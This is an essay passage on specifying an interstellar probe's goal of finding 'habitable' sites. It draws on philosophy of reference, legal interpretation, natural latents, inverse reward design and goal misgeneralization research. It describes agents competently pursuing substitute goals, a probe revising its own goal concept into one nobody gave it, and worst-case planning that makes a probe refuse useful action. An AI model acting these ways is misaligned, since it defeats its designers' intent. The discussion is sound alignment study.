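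People sometimes get through crises of this kind. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because of the Bible and later stops believing in God. She may decide that helping the poor is still right and find another basis for it in a moral theory or in ordinary decency. She can do this because she has other convictions to draw on, whereas a probe with a two-state model and a utility of 1 for "habitable" has none. Some critics of the search for a general rule of correspondence therefore think that a machine should learn how people would want their own concepts revised, and apply what it learns.

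Wentworth thinks that at least some latent variables correspond to something real. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an alien who examined one tree would learn something about the others. Anyone who wanted to make good predictions would have a reason to notice the pattern, whatever else they believed.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this thought into a theorem. It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment, $M^A$ and $M^B$. Both models cover two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. The result uses these conditions:

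- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probability to every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Mediation: in each agent's model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that agent's latent variable, so the latent explains everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone is enough to determine the latent.

A latent that meets both the mediation and redundancy conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about a distant chunk from the detailed state of this one.

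The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on observables and that mediation holds for both. Alice can then guarantee that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent. Here, "a function of" means that anyone who knew the value of $\Lambda^B$ could work out the value of $\Lambda^A$.

To see why, suppose that each observable alone determines Alice's latent. The two observables then share that information, and Bob's latent must contain it because his latent explains everything they share. The condition is also necessary. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since both satisfy mediation, and Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observable determines it.

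The result survives small errors in mediation and redundancy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. If the error in Bob's mediation condition is $\epsilon_{med}$, and each observable leaves at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\leq\epsilon_{med}+2\epsilon_{red}$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. Alice's variable is the median result of the first batch, which is whichever of heads or tails was more common, and Bob's is the bias. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

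They do not claim that every useful concept is a natural latent. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that quantity.

Air pressure in a dome is probably close to a natural latent, because two good barometers in different rooms would each reveal it and their remaining errors would be unrelated. If a probe's concepts fully explain why the two barometers agree, those concepts determine the pressure, however strange they are otherwise. This partly solves the pointers problem for "pressure", and *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the idea as a way to connect a human's model with the internals of a neural network.

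"Habitable" is a harder case. Suppose that 10% of green sites are poisonous and that neither of the probe's two instruments responds to the poison. The uncertainty about whether a green site is poisonous is then 0.47 bits, and neither instrument reduces it. The bound is 0.94 bits, more than the original uncertainty, so it guarantees nothing. A more general criticism, made after the 2025 paper appeared, is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine.

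### When the two sides predict different things

The designers could choose observables that do reveal the poison. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the health of two groups of colonists who live apart on the same kind of ground for fifty years. Either group's health would show fairly reliably whether the ground was poisonous. But the designers expected people at a green site to thrive, while the probe, which has found the toxin, predicts that both groups will fall ill. Their predictions for $X_1$ and $X_2$ now differ, so the theorem doesn't apply.

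A small disagreement can cause a large error in translation, as Wentworth and Lorell found in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. They imagine a communication channel that takes in a million bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, the chance of fifty heads in a row.

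The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions is only about 50 bits. Yet the first agent has a natural latent that contains the whole million-bit message, while the second has an empty one. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. No function of an empty variable can recover a million-bit message, so the first agent's latent can't be translated into the second's terms. A longer message and a smaller doubt can make the gap between the latents arbitrarily large compared with the gap between the predictions.

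Several readers questioned whether this is a flaw. One pointed out that a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly overturn a scientist's whole model of the brain, so a little evidence should sometimes change which concepts an agent uses. Another argued that the two agents in effect live in different worlds, and that people and machines trained on broadly similar data are unlikely to differ in this way. Realistic agents might also keep separate concepts for each hypothesis and weigh the hypotheses against each other.

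These replies seem to justify the agent's reasoning, but they give less reason to trust its goal. A probe that finds a toxin has a small amount of decisive evidence and should change its model. The designers wrote "habitable" without that evidence, so the change may cause the probe's concept to stop matching theirs just when the probe needs it to match.

As a partial repair, Wentworth and Lorell added to the same post a proof that bounds how far the two agents can differ about what a value of the latent implies for the observables. The bound applies to one kind of natural latent, which they build by resampling each variable given all the others. It gets weaker as the number of variables grows, and they call it "mediocre". *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* develops another version, for minds that look for the shortest description of their data. That version seems to rely on both minds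 having the same data, and the designers would have none from the planet.

The theorem can still be useful where predictions match, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ need not include everything the agents can observe. The designers and the probe could disagree about the colonists' health and still agree about barometer and thermometer readings. The designers could write the goal using only quantities like pressure and temperature, and expect those terms to carry over into almost any model the probe might build. But the goal would again be a list of physical conditions, and the poisonous site would meet them.

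Wentworth and Lorell point out that even if a suitable natural latent exists, the agents still have to work out which word goes with it. A probe might have one variable for places where people survive and another for places where they stay healthy, and the mathematics would not determine which one the designers had called "habitable".

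## What a word refers to in a case nobody foresaw

A probe could have complete data on a planet and still be unable to determine whether the word "habitable" applies to it. At the poisonous site, the designers' answer was clear, and the difficulty was getting the probe to reach it. But there may be sites for which the designers would have had no answer, because nobody who used the word had ever imagined such a place.

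### A planet where everyone sleeps through the winter

The probe might find a planet that takes four years to orbit its star. For three of those years, its air and weather suit people. In the fourth, the freezing lakes release a gas that spreads over the whole planet and puts every mammal into a deep sleep, and no dome the probe can build will keep it out. The sleepers need no food, hardly age, and wake healthy in the spring. The probe has tested this on animals and correctly predicts the same for people.

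Whether the planet is habitable depends on whether the word requires only that people can survive there unharmed all year, or also that they can be awake all year. Nobody has needed to decide, because every place on Earth that meets the first condition also meets the second. "Settlement" is unclear in the same way, since for one year in four all of a town's residents would be present but inactive.

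### Waismann's open texture

In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this possibility "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann's example is a cat next door that grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Cats don't do these things, so nothing anyone has said about cats settles which description is right.

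Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. The designers can do the same with "warm enough" by setting a minimum of 5 °C. They can't close the gaps in "habitable" this way, because they don't know where the gaps are.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn uses the example of "mother". Apart from adoption and step-parenting, the same woman nearly always used to produce the egg, carry the pregnancy and bring up the child. Medicine now allows a different woman to fill each role, and Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother. A child from a seedship would have a woman in only one of these roles.

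Shapiro and Roberts observe that in cases like these, a word's normal use rests on a presupposition, and the gap appears when the presupposition fails. Designers could therefore search for gaps by listing what they take for granted about habitable places. Someone who had been thinking about hibernation might include "People are awake there." Waismann thought that no such list could be complete, since one can always add more detail to a description.

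*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The difference matters for a probe. If it can't tell whether the animals will wake up, better instruments or another winter of observation may help. But once it knows they will, it can't determine by measuring more whether "habitable" covers a place like this.

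### Reference by underlying nature

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed a theory that gives many unforeseen cases an answer. They held that a word such as "water" or "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the familiar samples, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that this liquid isn't water, and wouldn't have been water in 1750 either, before chemists could have told the two apart.

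Waismann had used gold as an example of open texture. He asked what people would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. A chemist today would count the protons. Gold-198 is radioactive, but it is still gold because each nucleus has 79 protons. So if a probe's order mentions only water or gold, its designers can reasonably expect the word to clearly apply or clearly not apply to what the probe finds, even on a planet they know nothing about.

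Unlike "gold", "habitable" covers things with no common composition. People can live on a farm in Norway, in a submarine or in a sealed dome on the Moon, though these are made of different things. Whether a place is habitable depends on its relation to the inhabitants. A 60 °C hot spring suits some microbes but would kill a person, and a designer can make a planet habitable by altering the colonists instead of the planet. "Settlement" describes what people do in a place, whether their buildings are brick, steel or ice. Shapiro and Roberts think that words for artefacts, such as "house" and "chair", intuitively have open texture, and "settlement" seems closer to these than to "gold".

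Human physiology limits where people can live, so a defender of the theory could instead look for an underlying nature in the relation. This works for some cases. Villagers who had drunk from an arsenic-contaminated well for years were wrong to call it safe, even if no one at the time could have shown them why. But on the sleeping planet, the probe already has data on what the gas does to every organ, and it still has to decide whether people who sleep for a year are living there in the required sense.

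Putnam wrote that "importance is an interest-relative notion", although he thought that the important properties of a liquid or solid were normally structural. Shapiro and Roberts point out that people also classify for other reasons. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a botanist groups them with oranges. They also ask how anyone could tell which words are meant to refer to an underlying nature. They cite one suggestion, that speakers defer to scientists about such words. "Settlement" has no comparable group of experts, and planners, legislators and space advocates define it in incompatible ways.

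Even some scientific terms may need more than samples and an underlying nature to fix what they refer to. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, argues that a theory based on these gives an incomplete account of "homology", the biologist's word for the same structure in different species, such as a human arm and a bat's wing.

### One word, two quantities

In Newton's physics, an object's mass times its velocity is its momentum, and its mass stays the same however fast it moves. In Einstein's physics no single quantity does both jobs. Proper mass $m_0$ doesn't depend on speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum, but it increases with speed:

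$$m_r=\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

The two differ by about five parts in a billion at Earth's orbital speed, so Newton's followers had no reason to notice the difference. At 60% of the speed of light, they differ by 25%.

Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact of the matter about whether Newtonians used "mass" to refer to rest mass or relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that their word "partially referred" to both quantities.

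"Habitable" might partially refer to two properties equally: that people can survive in a place unharmed, and that they can be up and about there all year. Many sentences using the word would still be true or false. "Earth is habitable" is true on both readings, and "Venus is habitable" is false on both. The sentence would be neither true nor false only for a place like the sleeping planet, which has one property but not the other. This may be the most accurate description of the designers' word, but a utility function has to assign the planet a number, and partial reference doesn't supply one.

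In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) agrees that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to the definition of a scientific term, but argues that this imprecision does not normally make it indeterminate what the term refers to. Something similar is true of "habitable" on Earth, where a designer could include or omit "people can be awake all year" without changing which towns count as habitable. In the places a probe reaches, the same choice can change which ones count.

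### The islanders and the aeroplane

Mark Wilson described a case in 1982 in which the order of events determines which of two meanings a word has. In Jackman's version (*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, 1999), a man called Edwin lives on an isolated island where all birds fly and nothing else does. His people, the Druids, call these creatures "aves". They believe that all aves are living things and that only aves can fly.

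If Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the sky, he calls it an ave. When it lands and turns out to be a machine, he concludes that some aves aren't alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he doesn't call it an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that other things can fly too. Either way, he ends up with the same information about aeroplanes and thinks he is using the word as he always has. He had believed that all aves are alive and that everything that flies is an ave. His first encounter made one of these beliefs harder to give up, so he dropped the other when they conflicted.

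A probe could do the same on the sleeping planet. If it lands in spring, its test animals thrive and it records the planet as habitable. When winter comes and the animals sleep for a year, it concludes that people needn't be awake all year in a habitable place. If it lands in winter instead, the animals collapse within hours and it records the planet as uninhabitable. When it finds them healthy in spring, it concludes that people can survive unharmed in some uninhabitable places. Each correction would seem sensible to an engineer reading the log, but two identical probes could give opposite verdicts on the planet from the same complete set of data.

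Jackman gives a real example from zoology. Around 1820 naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a type found in Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking type from present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They discovered only later that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river, where one gradually shades into the other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi before going deep into Zimbabwe, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species.

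He concludes that what people mean by a word can depend partly on how they or others use it later, a view called temporal externalism. To state it more exactly, he treats a history $h$ as one complete course of events, past and future. If $E_h$ is the extension of a word in history $h$, then the extension is "settled" at a moment $m$ when

$$E_h=E_{h'}\quad\text{for all histories } h \text{ and } h' \text{ that pass through } m$$

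If the future is open and the landing season decides how the word "habitable" develops, the word's extension is not settled at launch, so the designers couldn't have found it by thinking harder. The extension would be settled after the landing, and Jackman would say that, in the history that actually happened, the word had had that extension all along.

He admits that many people, perhaps most, find it hard to believe that what someone meant in 1820 could depend on what naturalists did in 1823. He replies that they already interpret old words this way, whatever they believe about meaning in general. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism (2019)* defends the narrower claim that the view can be true of some natural-kind terms. That claim would apply more easily to the word "zebra" than to "settlement".

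If temporal externalism does apply to "habitable", it has the awkward consequence that a probe's verdict could help make itself correct. Jackman imagines a neighbour who relies on Edwin's expertise about aves and dies before any aeroplane arrives. Edwin's later usage could determine what the neighbour had been referring to. Designers who leave it to a probe to apply "habitable" are in much the same position as the neighbour.

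Jackman requires that a new use preserve enough of people's firmly held beliefs, and that no rival use preserve significantly more. This would stop a probe from deciding that "habitable" means "easy to reach". In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman adds that only changes with an epistemic motive, such as a new discovery, bear on what people meant earlier. A probe that widened "habitable" because it was short of fuel would be changing the word's meaning. But both requirements allow either verdict on the sleeping planet, since each probe revised its beliefs honestly in response to evidence.

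A probe could at least check whether it is in Edwin's position by going through its observations again in different orders, starting from its original definition each time, and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it does, the verdict depends on the order in which the probe happened to make its observations. The check wouldn't show which verdict to prefer, and it would miss gaps where every order happens to give the same answer.

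### Vehicles in the park

Judges often have to decide cases that a rule's drafters didn't foresee. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids roller skates, a bicycle or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a "core of settled meaning" and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases. In the penumbra, logic and the facts don't dictate a decision, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding, guided by some idea of what the rule ought to be.

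According to Schauer (2008), Hart was mainly addressing the legal realists, who doubted how far rules decide cases, but the famous response came from Lon Fuller, who wasn't a realist. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) attacked the idea of a settled core. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as anything on the road, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. Fuller thought that even easy cases are easy only because we can see what the rule is for.

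Fuller also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law.

A probe could face a case like that of the memorial truck. It might find a mild, fertile planet close to a star that will explode within a few centuries. Anyone would call the planet habitable in the ordinary sense, so a probe that consulted the mission's purpose only in doubtful cases would not consult it here. But if the designers launched the mission so that humanity would outlast a disaster on Earth, settling there would defeat that purpose.

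The mission's purpose may also decide whether the sleeping planet qualifies. If the mission is meant to keep the human species alive, the planet qualifies, and the sleepers save a year's food. If it is meant to found a society always in contact with Earth, a year of silence in every four counts heavily against the planet.

The designers may have had two purposes without ever asking which mattered more. Fuller mentions two possible purposes for the park rule, keeping the park quiet and protecting people out for a stroll. A noisy car defeats both, so nobody has to choose between them. A fast electric scooter is quiet but could still injure somebody. If the council never considered anything like a scooter, the rule's purpose may leave the case as unclear as its wording does. Considering the purpose still helps, because it rules out readings that nobody could have wanted, such as one that forbids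 the memorial but permits the scooter, though several readings may remain.

### Rescuing the utility function

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the related problem of what to do with a value when the thing valued turns out to be different from what we thought. *Rescuing the utility function*, a page on Arbital, a reference site he set up, gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no real heat, or they could decide that heat was always moving particles and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters. Yudkowsky recommends the second response. His default rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y takes over X's role in the utility function.

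De Blanc's translation map matches two models by their structure, whereas Yudkowsky asks what role the old concept played in people's values. He openly presents his rule as a claim about what people should do, and he doesn't think consistency alone can justify it. Someone who had erased every feeling about warmth would be consistent and would see no reason to restore those feelings. He addresses his argument to people who are still confused and can feel that giving up on warmth would be a loss. Yudkowsky thinks it may be lucky that humans can't rewrite their own code, because someone who has been talked out of a value can still recover it. A probe that deleted "habitable" from its utility function would have nothing left that could lead it to restore the term.

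Heat is an easy case because one thing in the new physics clearly corresponds to it. Yudkowsky also considers people who had valued the "warmth" of fireplaces and chilli peppers together. They might find two physical kinds of valuable warmth, or the discovery might change how they feel about one of them. The concept of a habitable place could split in a similar way:

| Possible successor to "habitable" | Farming village in Kenya | Sleeping planet | Sealed dome on the Moon |
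|---|---|---|---|
| People can survive there unharmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can be awake there all year | Yes | No | Yes |
| People could survive there if the machines broke down | Yes | Yes | No |

All three successors fit the village, and each could claim to play the old role. The probe could give each reading $i$ its own utility function $u_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and rate a site $s$ by

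$$U(s)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(s)$$

Suppose the probe uses only the first two readings. A colony on the sleeping planet would certainly survive, but that planet satisfies only the survival reading. Another planet satisfies both readings, but a colony there has a 60% chance of surviving, so it scores 0.6. If the survival reading has a weight of 0.7, the sleeping planet scores 0.7 and the probe goes there. If the weight is 0.5, the sleeping planet scores 0.5 and the probe chooses the other planet.

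If there is a fact about what the designers meant, the weights can be probabilities, and evidence can improve them. If Waismann or Field is right about this case, there is no such fact, and the weights instead express how much each kind of place is worth. Setting them is then a value judgement, even if it looks like an estimate.

Yudkowsky suggests a test that might help with the choice, which is to ask what you would have come to value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had ever suggested it was disturbing. The test works well for heat. On the sleeping planet it points to acceptance, because people who had always slept through the winter would probably find it normal. But people can also grow up taking bad conditions for granted, as the malnourished women in Nussbaum's study did, and the test would tend to point to accepting those conditions too.

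Another of his suggestions is to go back to an earlier stage of a mistaken concept. Suppose the people who loved warmth had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and so concluded that they valued caloric. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, they should return to their original feeling about warmth and start again from there, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Similarly, if the designers had defined "habitable" by a list of ranges because they believed that any place within the ranges was good for people, a probe that found otherwise could drop the list and return to the reason for it. It could do so only if the designers had stored their reasons along with the list.

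Yudkowsky considers three options for how much of people's moral theorizing to keep. We could keep their explicit moral theories wherever possible, distrust those with fragile reasoning behind them, or keep only the intuitions that came before any theory. He finds all three internally consistent and doesn't claim to know which is right. Arbital introduces the related idea of extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew all the facts, with the example of somebody who asks for orange juice when you know there is none in the refrigerator. Whether you should bring lemonade instead depends on why they wanted the juice and whether they would rather have nothing.

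### Changing the concept on purpose

If neither usage nor the facts determine an answer, people can choose one. Philosophers now call the deliberate revision of concepts conceptual engineering. Waismann had the idea by 1953, when he wrote that "we are not slaves of the existing language" and are free to redesign it. Shapiro and Roberts list some ways a community can deal with a new case. It can decide whether the old word applies, let the word have more than one sense, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

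Before 1905, physicists assumed that events simultaneous for one observer were simultaneous for all. Einstein improved the concept by making simultaneity relative to a frame of reference, so the same two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Apai and colleagues made a similar change when they replaced "habitable" with "suitable habitat for X". Tasker and colleagues preferred a new term, "Temperate Zone", to "habitable zone". The designers could go further and have the probe report separately whether people can survive at a site, whether they can be awake all year, and how long they would last without machines. These reports would describe the sleeping planet clearly, but the designers would still have to say which of these properties they wanted most.

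The philosopher Herman Cappelen argued in *Fixing Language* (2018) that people have very little control over what their words mean, because meaning depends on so much besides the speaker, including history and other speakers. But designers only need to change the definition in one machine, not in English as a whole, and they control that machine completely until launch.

Designers have less reason to let the machine do the revising. If a probe improves its own concept of "habitable" and then finds a site that satisfies the new version, it may have met a goal that nobody gave it. Waismann thought it was often impossible to say whether a word had changed its meaning, because the question was too blurred. Jackman's distinction gives a partial answer, since a revision made for convenience is no evidence of what the designers meant. A lone probe also lacks the other speakers who, in a human community,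 can refuse to go along with a revision.

Revising a concept before launch won't cover every case either. One of Waismann's stock examples of a simple definition was that a planet is a heavenly body revolving round the Sun. In 2006, after debate, the International Astronomical Union adopted a new definition that excluded Pluto. That definition also requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so astronomers have to use a separate definition for planets around other stars, including any that a Founder probe might reach.

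## Treating the written goal as evidence of what was meant

A probe that has to work out what its designers meant could start from the order they gave it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted, given the surroundings they had in mind when they wrote it, and not as the definition of its goal.

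They compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone who says "some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The listener infers the meaning partly from what the speaker could have said instead, and a machine can interpret its written reward the same way, by considering the other rewards its designers could have written.

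### From one order to many possible goals

In the model, a plan $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps it takes across grass. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Call the weights that express what the designers really want $w^*$, and the weights they wrote down $\tilde w$. The designers pictured some world $\tilde M$, and a machine that followed their written weights there would produce certain features on average, $\tilde\phi$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to write weights that would have had good results in the world they pictured:

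$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

The number $\beta$ stands for how good the designers are at this. If it is 0, they are equally likely to write anything. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights $w$ are the true ones:

$$P(w=w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

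Here $P(w)$ is how likely those weights seemed beforehand, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every order the designers might have written.

Suppose the designers picture only a warm site and a cold site, and write "go to the warm one". The probe considers three possible goals: a warm site is worth 1 and a cold one 0, the reverse, or both are worth the same. With $\beta=2$, designers who wanted warmth would write this order with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. Those who wanted cold would write it with probability 0.12, and those who didn't care with probability 0.5. If the probe considered the three goals equally likely beforehand, it now gives them probabilities of 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33.

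Now suppose the planet has a poison that didn't exist in the world the designers pictured. In that world, either order would have led to a site without poison. Designers who would hate the poison and designers who wouldn't mind it were equally likely to write this order, so reading it doesn't change the probe's beliefs about whether its designers would mind the poison. This improves on de Blanc's translation map, which gave the poisonous site the same value as a harmless one. The probe can infer that its order doesn't settle the question, provided that its designers also sent a description of the world they pictured.

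### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot in a grid of squares. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but she doesn't expect any lava and her written reward doesn't include it. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared how often the routes crossed lava for robots that used inverse reward design and robots that took the written reward literally.

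The experiment had four versions. In the simplest, the robot had an indicator for lava, but nothing in the training map showed what weight it should have. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The other two versions had no lava indicator. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each type of terrain. In one of these versions, the designer's reward came from a regression on the raw numbers, fitted to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, and in the other it came from a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

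Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written goal literally in both simple versions. The results with raw numbers were similar, even though the robot had no concept of lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the robot could value a square only after the classifier forced it into one of the three familiar types. If a classifier mistakes 5% of lava squares for the target, a map with 20 lava squares has a 64% chance of containing at least one false target.

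To calculate $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every order the designer could have written, so the researchers used approximations even on these small grids. They name this computation as an obstacle to using the method in complex environments.

### Where the caution comes from

Suppose a probe finds a good site on an unfamiliar blue clay. It calculates that the clay's weight in its designers' true goal is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a probe that maximizes expected value is indifferent between this site and an otherwise identical one on familiar rock. If the clay site is slightly closer to water, the probe builds there.

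Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in their appendix that maximizing expected reward over many possible goals is the same as planning with the average weights, so the machine's uncertainty about the goal has no effect on what it does. The robots in Lavaland avoided lava because the researchers added risk-averse planning. The robot draws a sample of possible weights and picks the plan whose worst result across that sample is best. The worst result for the clay is −10 and the worst for the rock is 0, so the probe builds on the rock.

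Worst-case planning has a trap of its own. Somebody has to choose which value of a feature counts as zero, and the choice is usually arbitrary. An engineer could code clay as 1 and rock as 0, or clay as 0 and rock as −1. The difference between the two sites is the same either way, but the probe's decision is not:

| Coding | Worst case for clay | Worst case for rock | The probe builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
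| Clay 1, rock 0 | −10 | 0 | Rock |
| Clay 0, rock −1 | 0 | −10 | Clay |

The remedy is to compare every plan with a common reference point. The researchers tried several, and the average features of the training world worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map. Another option was the robot's starting state, but with that reference, a robot that is very unsure about its goal tends to stay where it is. A probe in orbit that was this unsure would stay there with its embryos frozen.

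That would be common, because every site on another planet has something new about it, such as its gravity, dust or day length. If a site has five unfamiliar properties, each with a worst case of −10, its worst-case score starts 50 points below the score for doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The clay was as likely to be worth +10 as −10, but the cautious probe avoids it without learning which.

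The same difficulty arises with the two probes whose new models had the same structure, one distinguishing poisonous from harmless ground and the other dark rock from pale. Neither poison nor dark rock was in the world the designers pictured, so the order gives no guidance on either. A probe that starts with the same beliefs about both will avoid both, even though only the poison matters to anyone.

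*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more loosely, as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible goals. A probe following that rule could accept small uncertainties and refuse large ones. It would be better still for the probe to learn the clay's true weight before choosing. It would then build on the clay only if the weight was +10, for an expected gain of about 3.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, but a probe several light-years away would have to wait years for each answer.

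### Dangers that the features don't show

Caution about new things works only if the probe can detect that they are new. If none of its instruments responds to a poison, a poisonous site has the same features as a harmless one, and both get the same reward under every possible goal.

A subtler failure occurs when the sensors do respond but the true goal can't be written in terms of their readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that sees Lavaland only as red, green and blue values. On their maps the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. With pure colours, yellow is red plus green, so any weights that make the target worth 1 and grass −0.2 must make lava worth 1.2, more than the target. Because every goal the robot can represent with those two values gives lava the same value, the robot enters the lava even when it plans for the worst case.

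The method also assumes the designers were right about the world they did picture. If they wrongly believed that some level of carbon dioxide was harmless at home, the probe would treat their order as good evidence that it was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled only simple, independent errors and left systematic ones for later work.

### When the goal comes from examples

Instead of writing out weights, designers could train the probe in thousands of simulated missions and reward it for the successful ones. The probe may then end up pursuing something other than what they rewarded, even if the reward was correct in every simulation.

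Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past monsters and obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The failure in Hein and Baxter's equation 5 is different because a probe far from home can no longer do anything useful.

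In another of their games, an agent earned its reward by opening chests with keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys became plentiful, the agent still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned nothing. A Founder probe trained where building materials were scarce might also hoard them when they are plentiful.

More varied training helps a great deal. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on the cheese's usual corner until its position varied over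 quite a large area. So a few simulated towns without residents might teach a probe that "settlement" means the community and not the buildings, if its designers had thought of the difference.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that try to minimize an agent's largest shortfall from the best possible reward. It also checks whether the agents that fail are confused or are competently pursuing a substitute goal. These agents performed well on levels where the intended and substitute goals coincided. On levels where the goals differed, they scored well on the substitute goal, which the researchers had never used for training.

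Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one goal and others with two in sequence. They then gave each agent pairs of objects, most of which it had never encountered, and recorded which it went to. The choices were far from random, even though nothing in training had determined them. When each object was given a single score, separately for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

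The agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second, even when those features no longer brought any reward. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and the second goal's other feature much less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences, much as the order of Edwin's encounters with the aeroplane changed what he meant by "aves".

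Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one test, where an agent trained to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Designers might not have predicted either result from first principles. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it also worked for kinds of training they hadn't used to fit it. That is encouraging, but the model covers small networks in mazes and may not extend to a system that could run a colony.

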